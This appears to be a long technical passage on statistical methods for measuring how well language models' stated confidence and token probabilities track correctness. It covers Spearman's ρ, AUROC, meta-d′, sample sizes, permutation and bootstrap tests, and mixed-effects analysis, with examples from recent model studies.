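If a model improves from 70% to 90% accuracy and its confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before, ρ falls by about a third. Ranking models by ρ can therefore put a more accurate model below a less accurate one whose confidence separates right from wrong no better. Low accuracy also reduces ρ, since p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, is the same at 10% as at 90%.

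Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report a low correlation in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state that chance for each. Of the 87 conjectures left after an audit, it settled 9. The AUROC was 0.714, which the formula converts to a ρ of 0.23 (ties among the stated chances would raise it slightly). Even this weak correlation could help a mathematician choose where to spend effort, since the model settled 6 of the 26 conjectures it had rated at 0.70 or above and only 3 of the 61 it had rated lower. However, the nine successes are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

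In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. Each model stated its confidence along with its answer. DeepSeek was right on 90.9% of the questions and had an AUROC of 0.956, and Sonnet was right on 91.9% and had an AUROC of 0.937. If no confidence scores were tied, these excellent AUROCs would give a ρ of only 0.45 for DeepSeek and 0.41 for Sonnet.

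### Why a coarse signal can look better

Ties in confidence don't change the derivation much. Midranks leave the difference in mean rank at n(AUROC − ½), as long as AUROC counts a tie as one half. They do reduce the spread of the ranks, by the factor √(1 − Σf³) that limits the correlation between a coarse signal and a continuous one. So

ρ ≈ 2√(3p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − ½) / √(1 − Σf³)

Suppose a model's confidence is "certain" on every right answer and "uncertain" on every wrong one. The shares f are then p and 1 − p, the denominator becomes √(3p(1 − p)), and ρ is exactly 1. A continuous signal that separates right from wrong answers just as well has a ρ of 0.87 at 50% accuracy and 0.52 at 90%. Its ρ is lower because it also ranks the right answers among themselves, even though they all have the same grade.

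This biases comparisons between stated confidence, which has many ties, and token probability, which has few. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 90 are right. Its stated confidence is "certain" for 86 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.78 and a ρ of 0.56. Its token probabilities have no ties and an AUROC of 0.85, but their ρ is only 0.36. Ranking the two by ρ would therefore strongly favor stated confidence, even though token probability better separates right answers from wrong ones.

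Real confidence signals can come close to having only two levels. In *ConfidenceBench*, by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave nearly all of its answers a confidence near 25% or between 80% and 100%, while Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range. Comparing the two models by ρ would favor Gemini for reasons unrelated to discrimination. For right-or-wrong grades, AUROC is the better main measure. A paper that reports only ρ should at least give the accuracy and the share of answers at each confidence level, so that readers can convert ρ to AUROC.

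### Harder questions lower AUROC too

AUROC depends on how hard the questions are, though not on the share of right answers as such. Grimbly separated the two by comparing token-probability confidence in English and 16 African languages on translations of the same exam questions. Across seven models, AUROC averaged 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where accuracy was half that in English.

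Randomly discarding correct English answers until the accuracies matched did not change this gap, but it would have changed ρ. At an AUROC of 0.82, cutting accuracy from 80% to 40% this way raises ρ from 0.44 to 0.54.

Grimbly then matched the accuracies by keeping only the hardest English questions, and the gap nearly disappeared. On the hardest tenth of the questions, AUROC in English was just 0.54. Across 287 combinations of model and language, AUROC rose with accuracy along roughly the same curve.

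*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) explains why this should happen even to a perfect judge of its own answers. On hard questions, more answers are guesses, and nobody can predict which guesses will be right. A low AUROC may therefore mean that the model judges its answers badly, or that it had little information to base them on. Psychologists have been trying to separate these two explanations for about forty years.

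### Gamma and its critics

In 1984, the psychologist Thomas Nelson argued for using Goodman and Kruskal's gamma to measure how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014) describe his argument in *How to measure metacognition*. Gamma requires no assumptions about how the evidence behind a judgment is distributed. Signal detection theory, which models a judgment as noisy evidence compared with a cut point, usually assumes normal distributions. Nelson also wanted a measure with no "built-in relation" to how well people did on the memory test.

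Gamma became very common in memory research, but critics working in signal detection theory showed that it depends on how freely people give high ratings. Masson and Rotello found this in extensive simulations. They warned that two groups could have different gammas because one rated more cautiously, and that a researcher might mistake this for a difference in self-knowledge. Fleming and Lau make the same objection to phi, the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. In their extreme example, someone too shy to report high confidence rates every answer low, so the ratings don't vary and can't correlate with correctness.

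Fleming and Lau prefer AUROC to both, because it uses every possible cut point between high and low confidence instead of depending on where the person puts it. In principle this avoids the bias, but AUROC still rises when the task gets easier, so it doesn't meet Nelson's other requirement.

### What meta-d′ tries to correct

Meta-d′ is an attempt to remove the effect of task performance. It starts from d′, the usual measure of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart, such as positive and negative reviews. In the basic model, each review produces a quantity of internal evidence. The evidence varies randomly around one average for positive reviews and a lower one for negative reviews, with the same normal spread, and d′ is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Researchers estimate it as

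d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of positive reviews labeled positive, the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews labeled positive, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve.

An ideal observer bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and is more confident the further that evidence lies from the cut point. Its d′ and cut point determine how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the real d′ gives the M-ratio, or metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that confidence makes full use of the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 is usually read as a loss of 30% of that evidence.

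For an ideal observer with no preference for either label, the model gives the following values. The last column assumes no ties.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC | M-ratio | ρ with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.96 | 1 | 0.24 |

The observer judges its own answers perfectly in every row, but AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.96. ρ first rises with AUROC and then falls as wrong answers become rare. Neither measure alone can therefore show whether one model judges its own answers better than another model with different accuracy on the task.

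The M-ratio stays constant only if the model behind it is right. Guggenmos tested whether it does on data from thousands of people in the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments. The ratio fell slightly as d′ rose, and subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead did worse. The ratio was also unstable. Among people with at least 400 trials, 2.4% had a negative ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with fewer than 200 trials per person, these shares were 4% and 10%.

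### Seventeen measures compared

*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) is the most thorough comparison so far. It tests 17 measures on six large datasets from the same database, all from experiments in which people chose between two options and rated their confidence. Five of the measures are traditional: meta-d′, AUROC, gamma, phi, and the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers. Each also has two adjusted versions, one divided by the value expected from the person's task performance and one with that value subtracted. The adjusted versions of meta-d′, the M-ratio and meta-d′ minus d′, already existed, and Rahnev devised the other eight. The remaining two measures, meta-noise and meta-uncertainty, come from explicit models of how confidence becomes inaccurate.

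To test whether the measures work, Rahnev altered a small share of the ratings, lowering confidence by one point on right answers and raising it by one point on wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when 2% of trials were altered and to 0.72 when 6% were. The larger such a drop is relative to a measure's ordinary fluctuations, the more precise the measure. Sixteen measures were about equally precise, but meta-uncertainty was clearly noisier.

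The number of trials mattered more than the choice among those sixteen measures. The first column of results below gives the average drop in each measure after spoiling 2% of trials, in standard deviations of the measure's normal fluctuation. Split-half reliability is the correlation between estimates from odd and even trials.

| Trials | Drop after spoiling 2% | Split-half reliability, average | M-ratio's reliability across days |
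|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 400 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

Rahnev also tested what else affects the measures. The next table shows how much each measure changed, in standard deviations (Cohen's d), when the task got easier and when recoding made ratings higher overall. An ideal measure would have zeros in both columns.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher ratings |
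|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Difference in average confidence | 1.81 | 0.54 |
| Phi | 1.34 | 0.81 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |
| Gamma divided by expected gamma | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Gamma, which Nelson had hoped would be independent of performance, depended on it most. AUROC also depended on the general level of the ratings, although in theory it shouldn't. Spearman's ρ wasn't among the 17 measures, but phi is the most similar one that was. Phi rose least of the traditional measures as the task got easier, perhaps because the factor √(p(1 − p)) was already lowering it.

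Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect and that the M-ratio remains a good default. Rahnev recommends using several measures, a fairly easy task with a single level of difficulty, and at least 100 trials per person, or 400 for comparing people. Rahnev also warns against assuming that an M-ratio below 1 means information was lost, since mixing levels of difficulty can change the ratio too.

Much of this should carry over to language models, but most tests of models aren't two-choice tasks. Servajean and Servajean built three two-choice tasks and ran 10,000 to 20,000 trials per model on each. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 had M-ratios from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC correlated strongly with d′ (ρ = 0.9). In one comparison, Mistral had a higher M-ratio when sorting spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had when judging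 sentiment, but a lower AUROC because its task performance was lower.

For open-ended questions, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) treats the M-ratio as undefined and measures how much information confidence carries about correctness. Over 224,000 trials, the amount of information varied by a factor of nearly two among four models, and accuracy didn't predict it. Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models did worse, but that result was largely an artifact of an automatic grader whose errors depended on answer length, and it disappeared after regrading.

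### Recent results from language models

Evidence is mixed on whether current models' stated confidence tracks correctness, and much of the disagreement comes from the tests. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness. The models had to match the answers to their writers, a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male, and state their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, which many models attributed to an adult. Lee reports Pearson's r between confidence and correctness.

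| Model | Matches | Average confidence | Standard deviation | r | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 324 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 0.032 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 396 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 309 | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 | 0.043 |
| Grok 4.5 | 393 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 396 | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 | < 0.001 |

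Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation, and three models were significantly more confident when wrong. Lee points out that DeepSeek's confidence barely varied, which left little to correlate. But a narrow range can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the widest range and its correlation was still near zero.

The p-values are also too low, as Lee acknowledges, because the matches aren't independent. Each session produced three matches, and a model that got one wrong had to get another wrong. If each session counted as one observation, Claude's r of 0.12 would have a p-value of about 0.22, and Gemini's negative correlation would no longer be significant either. A more basic problem is that the study used only three texts. If a model always misplaces the same text and is always slightly surer about that one, hundreds of repetitions will produce a strongly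 significant negative correlation that reflects only that text. The study shows that confidence can fail badly on a misleading question, but not how often it does.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reported a more favorable result with invented patient descriptions. A small model, GPT-4.1 nano, had to decide whether a patient's cognitive problems came from an Alzheimer-type disorder or from depression. Nazzal varied how strongly the symptoms favored one diagnosis and whether information was missing or contradictory. On 108 trials that had a correct answer, the model was right 93.5% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.876. Its confidence was still about 5 points higher on right answers after allowing for the strength of the evidence, the quality of the information and the prompt.

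Without ties, that AUROC would correspond to a ρ of only 0.32 at this accuracy. Claude's 0.12 in Lee's study is a Pearson's r, so the comparison is rough, but at Claude's overall accuracy of about 87%, a ρ of 0.12 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.60. Confidence does seem to have been more informative in the medical test. One likely reason is that the cases ranged from obvious to doubtful, so confidence could vary with their difficulty.

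The medical result rests on seven wrong answers, all on moderately clear Alzheimer-type cases with contradictory or missing information. On such cases with contradictory information, the model was right 44% of the time but stated an average confidence of 73%. Nazzal also estimated an M-ratio of 0.31, from a meta-d′ of 1.07 and a d′ of 3.46, but calls the estimate exploratory. The meta-d′ seems inconsistent with the AUROC, since an ideal observer with a d′ near 1 would have an AUROC of about 0.66. With so few errors, all of the same kind, the ratio is best disregarded.

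Nazzal ran the same test on four other OpenAI models. GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and GPT-5 nano 0.644. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC was undefined, as ρ would be, though its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to measure whether confidence correlates with right and wrong answers.

With so few wrong answers, grading errors matter a great deal. Meyer and colleagues checked every answer that automatic grading had marked wrong and found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. One was "Hazell", where the answer key had "James Hazell". If DeepSeek's four had typical confidence for right answers, leaving them marked wrong would have made the model look overconfident, cutting its AUROC from 0.956 to about 0.82 and its ρ from 0.45 to 0.37.

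Meyer and colleagues also found that agreement among repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones less well than stated confidence did. They drew three more answers to each question and counted how many matched the original. This count had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. All three extra answers repeated four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

Stated confidence can correlate positively with correctness but be more closely related to something else. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. After the study removed what stated confidence shared with calibrated token probabilities, the remainder still predicted the decision to abstain, but it predicted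 correctness only at near chance.

### Answers that are partly right

When answers have quality scores, as summaries and programs often do, Spearman's ρ can use the scores directly, whereas AUROC needs a cut-off to divide the answers into right and wrong. An invented example with six answers illustrates the effect this cut-off can have.

| Answer | Quality | Rank by signal A | Rank by signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
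| 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 |

If an answer needs a quality score of at least 0.7 to count as right, signal A has an AUROC of 1 and signal B has 0.88. If 0.2 is enough, A has 0.80 and B has 1. Spearman's ρ with the quality scores doesn't require a cut-off, and it is 0.71 for A and 0.83 for B.

Huang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in GPT-3.5's answers to more than 11,000 trivia questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer and compared several confidence signals. The probability of the whole answer did worse than other signals when the cut-off for counting an answer as correct was below 0.2, but was the best signal when the cut-off was above 0.8. Researchers could therefore favor a signal, even unintentionally, by their choice of cut-off. To address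 this, Huang and colleagues propose a calibration error based on ranks.

Continuous quality scores also remove the limit of √(3p(1 − p)), so ρ can reach 1 whatever the average quality. The limit partly returns when many scores are tied, as when most programs pass either all of their tests or none. ρ also gives the order of bad answers as much weight as the order of good ones. If users care only whether a summary is good enough to publish, and there is a defensible standard for that, AUROC at that standard is a better measure. Without such a standard, it helps to report ρ along with AUROC at several cut-offs.

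Forecast accuracy is also a matter of degree. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) asked models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win in real soccer matches, and for an overall confidence. A forecast's Brier score is its squared error, so lower is better. The study ranked confidence separately for each combination of model version, available information and prompt, to avoid pooling models that use the confidence scale differently. From the least to the most confident group, the average Brier score fell from 0.620 to 0.423, and the share of matches in which the outcome the model rated most likely occurred rose from 49.8% to 73.1%.

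### Success rates estimated from repeated tries

A success rate estimated from k tries at a question contains random error, which lowers its correlation with confidence.

Suppose a model's true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over many questions, and that its confidence equals the true rate every time. No signal could do better. The ρ between this confidence and the estimated rates is

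ρ = √(k / (k + 2))

| Tries per question | Highest expected ρ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 |

The first row is the ordinary case of one graded answer per question. Accuracy is 50% and AUROC is 5/6, so ρ is only 0.58 even when the model's confidence equals its chance of answering each question correctly. Reaching the limit of 0.87 at this accuracy would require ranking every right answer above every wrong one, which a model can't do reliably if the outcome depends partly on chance.

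The loss is much greater when questions are similar in difficulty. If true success rates lie only between 0.6 and 0.8, ten tries per question limit Pearson's r to about 0.37, and even a hundred limit it to about 0.79. A low ρ on questions of similar difficulty may therefore reflect noise in the estimated success rates more than the quality of the confidence signal.

Researchers can check how noisy the success rates are by splitting each question's tries into two halves and correlating the two sets of rates. If this correlation is low, no confidence signal can correlate strongly with either set. The confidence signal and the success rate should also come from separate tries. If the signal is the agreement among 20 answers and the success rate is computed from the same 20, both contain the same random error, which can make ρ too high.

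Averaging confidence over models is another way to estimate how easy a question is, but it doesn't test whether one model's confidence is informative, and a user who sees only one model's confidence doesn't have the average. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, average confidence across models had a ρ of 0.50 with item difficulty over 524 questions, although each model's own confidence was nearly constant and barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

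The estimation problem disappears if researchers know the true probabilities. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses a known random process to generate short memos from fixed templates, so the exact probability of each outcome follows from the text. Researchers can then compare a model's stated probability with the true one for every memo. However, these probabilities describe outcomes in an artificial world, and researchers still need repeated tries to estimate a model's chance of answering an ordinary question correctly.

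## How many answers are needed

A ρ computed from a limited number of answers differs by chance from the value an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. Two unrelated signals often have a ρ above 0.3 or below −0.3 when it is computed from ten answers, but almost never when it is computed from 200.

### The size of chance correlations

If two signals are unrelated, every way of pairing their values is equally likely. Over all pairings, ρ averages zero and has a standard deviation of exactly 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of answers.

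Ties don't change this. The sum of products in the numerator of ρ has a standard deviation of √(S_x × S_y/(n − 1)) over the pairings, where S_x and S_y are the sums of squares of the two lists of ranks. Dividing by the denominator, √(S_x × S_y), leaves 1/√(n − 1), whether or not the lists contain midranks. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, prove the matching result for large samples. They add that tests for tied data had lacked a proper basis because the published theory mostly assumed continuous variables.

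| Answers | Standard deviation of ρ with no association | Smallest ρ with p below 0.05 | 95% interval around an observed ρ of 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.65 | −0.31 to 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.45 | −0.05 to 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.15 to 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.29 to 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.37 to 0.47 |

The two-sided p-value is the share of pairings that give a ρ at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. The third column assumes no ties. The value in the last column, 0.42, is GPT-4's ρ on common-sense questions.

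### Counting the orderings

For very small samples, we can work out the p-value by counting. Four answers without ties can come in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. One order matches the ranking in the other list and one reverses it, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/24, or about 0.083, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Five answers can be ordered in 120 ways, so a perfect match has a two-sided p-value of 2/120, or 0.017. The next-best result, with two neighbors swapped, has a ρ of 0.90. Four orders give that value, so its p-value is 2 × (1 + 4)/120, or 0.083. With five answers, a positive correlation is therefore significant at the 0.05 level only if the match is perfect.

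Ties reduce the number of distinct arrangements. If three of five answers have the same stated confidence, only 20 remain and the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. Right-or-wrong grades have the same problem when errors are rare. Twenty answers with a single error also allow only 20 arrangements, so p can't fall below 0.10 even if the error has the lowest confidence.

Much software doesn't count orders. It uses an approximation that Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, recommends only for sufficiently large samples:

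t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

The software then looks up t in Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a ρ of 0.90 from five items, this gives p = 0.037 instead of the exact 0.083. Hwang and colleagues reported a ρ of 0.90 that probably came from five averages, so whether that result counts as significant depends on which method is used.

### The permutation test

A permutation test does the same counting for any sample, with or without ties. It replaces tied values with midranks, computes ρ, then shuffles one column many times and records how often the shuffled ρ is at least as far from zero as the original. A computer can go through every arrangement when there are few answers, and 10,000 random shuffles are enough for most purposes when there are more.

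The expressed confidence in the eight invented answers used earlier to compute ρ by hand had one group of three tied values and two groups of two, so there are 8!/(3! × 2! × 2!) = 1,680 distinct arrangements. Ten of these give a ρ of 0.852 or more, and ten give −0.852 or less. The exact p-value is therefore 20/1,680, or 0.012, while the t approximation gives 0.007.

Ruscio writes that such a test may be the best way to check for any association. It needs no assumption about the shape of the data, but it requires interchangeable answers, and repeated answers to the same question are not interchangeable. It also tests whether the signals are unrelated, which is a stronger condition than a true ρ of zero. For example, stated scores could scatter widely when token probability is very high or very low and bunch in the middle otherwise. The true ρ could then be zero, but the standard deviation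 of the sample ρ would exceed 1/√(n − 1), and the test would reject too often. Dividing ρ by a standard error estimated from the data avoids this in large samples. *Completing and studentising Spearman's correlation in the presence of ties* (2025) proves that, for discrete data, the error rate of a test of this type approaches the correct value as the sample grows.

### Confidence intervals from a formula

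A p-value concerns only whether ρ could be zero. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, which is more useful for deciding whether a signal is any good. The usual method begins with Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1 so that the sampling error is closer to a normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, estimate the variance of z as

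(1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)

For a ρ of 0.42 from 50 answers, z is 0.448 and its standard error is √(1.088/47), or 0.152. The points 1.96 standard errors below and above z are 0.149 and 0.746. Applying the hyperbolic tangent, which reverses the transformation, gives an interval for ρ from 0.15 to 0.63. With 200 answers, the standard error is 0.074 and the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.53.

Bonett and Wright also computed how many observations an interval of a given width requires. These are their figures for 95% intervals.

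| Expected ρ | Total width 0.3 | Total width 0.2 | Total width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 169 | 382 | 1,517 |
| 0.40 | 132 | 295 | 1,173 |
| 0.70 | 60 | 129 | 503 |
| 0.90 | 16 | 27 | 86 |

Halving the width takes about four times as many answers. Weak correlations also need the most data, and most of the correlations between internal and expressed confidence are weak. (Rahnev's advice for other measures of confidence, at least 100 trials per person and 400 for comparing people, is of the same order.)

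The formula worked well in Bonett and Wright's own simulations, where between 94.0% and 95.8% of the intervals contained the true value. The simulations used bivariate normal data. Their results also apply to data that a strictly increasing transformation could make bivariate normal, but not to stated confidence when half the values are 95. Pohle and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found such approximations inaccurate. They derive a variance that one can estimate from the data, even with ties, and provide an R package for it.

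### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses the sample as a stand-in for the population. One draws n answers at random with replacement from the original n, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps both of its signals. One then re-ranks the new sample, computes ρ, and repeats the whole process a few thousand times. The simplest bootstrap interval is the middle 95% of the resulting values. A refined version, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), shifts the two cut-offs to allow for bias and skew.

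Ruscio compared BCa intervals with intervals from three formulas, using simulated data in which both variables had only four or five ordered categories. The study covered 176 conditions, with sample sizes from 25 to 200 and 1,000 simulated samples per condition. BCa intervals contained the true ρ about as often as they should in 90% of the conditions. Bonett and Wright's formula did so in 56%, and the two older formulas did so in 64% and 67%.

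In the 48 conditions most relevant to language models, where 55% or 60% of the cases fell in one category, the bootstrap did well in 44 and Bonett and Wright's formula in 27. Most of the difference came from strong correlations. At a true ρ of 0.30 or less, the methods were about equally good, so the formula is probably adequate for the weak correlations typical of this field. Token probability also helps because it has few ties, unlike Ruscio's data.

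The bootstrap also works poorly in small samples. Ruscio found its coverage erratic at 25 cases. *The Assessment of Performance of Correlation Estimates in Discrete Bivariate Distributions* (2015) found that, with ten cases and a true correlation of 0.5 or less, nearly every method it tried gave 95% intervals that were wider than 1 on average, which is more than half the scale from −1 to 1.

The bootstrap interval can fail in two ways that are easy to miss. If five answers are in perfect order, every resample is too, and the interval runs from 1 to 1 as if there were no uncertainty. And if a model's confidence is 95 on all but two of 200 answers, about 13% of the resamples will contain neither exception, so every confidence in them is the same and ρ is undefined. Software that silently drops these resamples makes the interval look more reliable than it is, so researchers should report how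 many there were.

### A significant ρ can be useless

With enough answers, almost any correlation is statistically significant. At n = 12,000, a ρ of 0.024 has a p-value below 0.01, but two signals with that correlation rank a random pair of answers in the same order only about 50.8% of the time. If one signal is a right-or-wrong grade and half the answers are right, the same ρ corresponds to an AUROC of 0.51.

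The table of correlations by Kumar and colleagues has the opposite problem. Its caption calls all 30 values significant at p < 0.01, although one is 0.00 and three are 0.01 or −0.01. For correlations this small, p falls below 0.01 when

n > 1 + (2.576/ρ)²

A ρ of 0.01 is significant only with more than 66,000 answers. Even if it was rounded down from almost 0.015, it would take about 29,500. The 0.00 could have been almost 0.005 before rounding, which would still take more than 265,000. Kumar and colleagues say they used every question in each collection, but the largest, CommonsenseQA, has only about 12,000, so these four values can't have been significant.

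Two more correlations are very doubtful. RiddleSense and OpenBookQA have around 6,000 questions each, so ρ would have to reach about 0.033 to be significant, but the table gives 0.02 for one and −0.02 for the other. Whether the −0.04 on ARC is significant depends on which questions were included. Liu and Cohan (2026) report in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that ARC's harder part has 2,590 questions. With that many, the smallest significant value is 0.05.

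None of this affects the main finding about GPT-4, whose lowest value, 0.35, would be significant with 60 answers. But a reader could take the caption to mean that the oldest model's confidence had a small but real connection with its token probabilities, and the table gives no evidence of one.

It is better to decide in advance what range of correlations is too small to matter. Rodriguez and Williams call this a region of practical equivalence and combine it with a Bayesian version of the bootstrap. Suppose a team treats anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible. A ρ of 0.03 from 12,000 answers has an interval of about 0.01 to 0.05, so it is statistically significant but negligible. A ρ of 0.20 from 50 answers has an interval from −0.09 to 0.46. It isn't significant, but the correlation could still be strong enough to be useful, so it would be wrong to conclude that there is none, and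 the team needs more answers.

MRC CBU's *Table of sample sizes required for tests* quotes a rule that 8/r² observations give at least an 80% chance of detecting a Pearson correlation of r. A Spearman correlation of the same size takes slightly more to detect. The rule gives about 45 answers for a correlation of 0.42, 200 for 0.20 and 800 for 0.10. Detecting the average correlation of 0.135 that Zhang and colleagues found between single answers would take about 440 answers, more than twice the 200 questions they used from each large task. They could still detect it overall because they had hundreds of settings.

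### Comparing two signals on the same answers

Researchers often want to know which of two signals, such as token probability and stated confidence, is more closely related to answer quality. It isn't enough to find that only one correlation is significant. With 200 answers, a correlation of 0.15 is significant and one of 0.13 isn't, but the difference between them is too small to support a conclusion.

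Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is also a poor test, because both signals describe the same answers. If the sample includes unusually easy questions, both correlations will probably shift in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

A paired bootstrap takes this into account. Each row of the data holds an answer's two signals and its quality score. The bootstrap resamples whole rows, computes both correlations in each resample and subtracts one from the other. The middle 95% of these differences is a 95% confidence interval for the true difference.

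Measuring both signals on the same answers can make the interval for the difference between their correlations much narrower. Suppose one signal has a ρ of 0.40 with quality and the other 0.30, each measured on 200 answers. If the correlations come from separate sets of answers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09 and the interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.28. If they come from the same answers and the signals have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the standard error is about 0.04 (using the formula for normal data) and the interval excludes zero. Pohle and colleagues show that several rank correlations from one sample are jointly normal when the sample is large, and give their covariances, so one can also compute the interval without resampling.

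With right-or-wrong grades, the same bootstrap should use AUROC, because more data doesn't remove the advantage that ρ gives to coarse signals.

### Several answers to the same question

So far, n has been the number of independent answers. If a model answers 50 questions 20 times each, the file has 1,000 rows, but answers to the same question tend to have similar token probabilities and similar stated confidence. For a test of no association, the effective number of answers is roughly

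n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where m is the number of answers per question, and a and b are the correlations between two answers to the same question on the first and second signal. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the 1,000 rows are worth about 86 independent answers. The standard error is 0.11, not the 0.03 that ordinary software would assume.

The remedy is to resample questions instead of answers. Whenever the bootstrap draws a question, it includes all 20 answers to that question. A permutation test can likewise shuffle whole blocks, matching the 20 stated confidences for one question with the 20 token probabilities for another. Questions about a shared passage, or items from a single source document, can be kept together in the same way. If the answers form a sequence, as in one long conversation, neighboring answers may be related, and Pohle and colleagues have a version of their standard error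 for that case.

With very few items, such as the three exam answers in Lee's study, no method helps.

### Many models on the same questions

The reverse design, in which many models answer one set of questions, causes a less obvious problem that psychologists have studied in people. In memory experiments, researchers correlate each participant's confidence ratings with later recall, using gamma or another coefficient, then use a t test to check whether the average differs from zero.

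*Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* (Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues, 2014) simulated such experiments with no true relation between ratings and memory. The t test should then give a false positive 5% of the time. When some items were easier to remember than others, the rate was much higher, and in the worst cases it was over 30%. This happened with every coefficient tested, including gamma, Pearson's r and measures from signal detection theory.

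In any short list, the items that people rate highly will, by chance, be slightly easier or harder to remember than the rest. All participants see the same list, so the same chance difference affects all of them. Adding participants makes the estimate of that difference more precise, which makes false positives more frequent, while adding items makes the difference itself smaller.

An average ρ over 30 models on the same 50 questions has the same structure, with models in place of participants. The danger may well be greater here. Murayama and colleagues assumed that different people's ratings of an item correlate at only 0.3, and models trained on similar text could easily agree more than that.

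Murayama and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between participants and between items at once. For language models and right-or-wrong grades, it could be

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + u_model + w_question + (β₁ + v_model) × confidence

where p is the chance that a model answers a question correctly. The u terms let some models be better than others, the w terms let some questions be easier, and the v terms let confidence be more informative in some models. The test is whether β₁, the average effect of confidence, differs from zero. In the simulations, its false positives stayed close to 5%, and it detected real relations about as often as the t tests did.

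Someone who prefers to keep ρ can resample the questions, use the same resampled set for every model, and average the models' correlations in each resample. The resulting interval applies to new questions of the same kind but not to new models.

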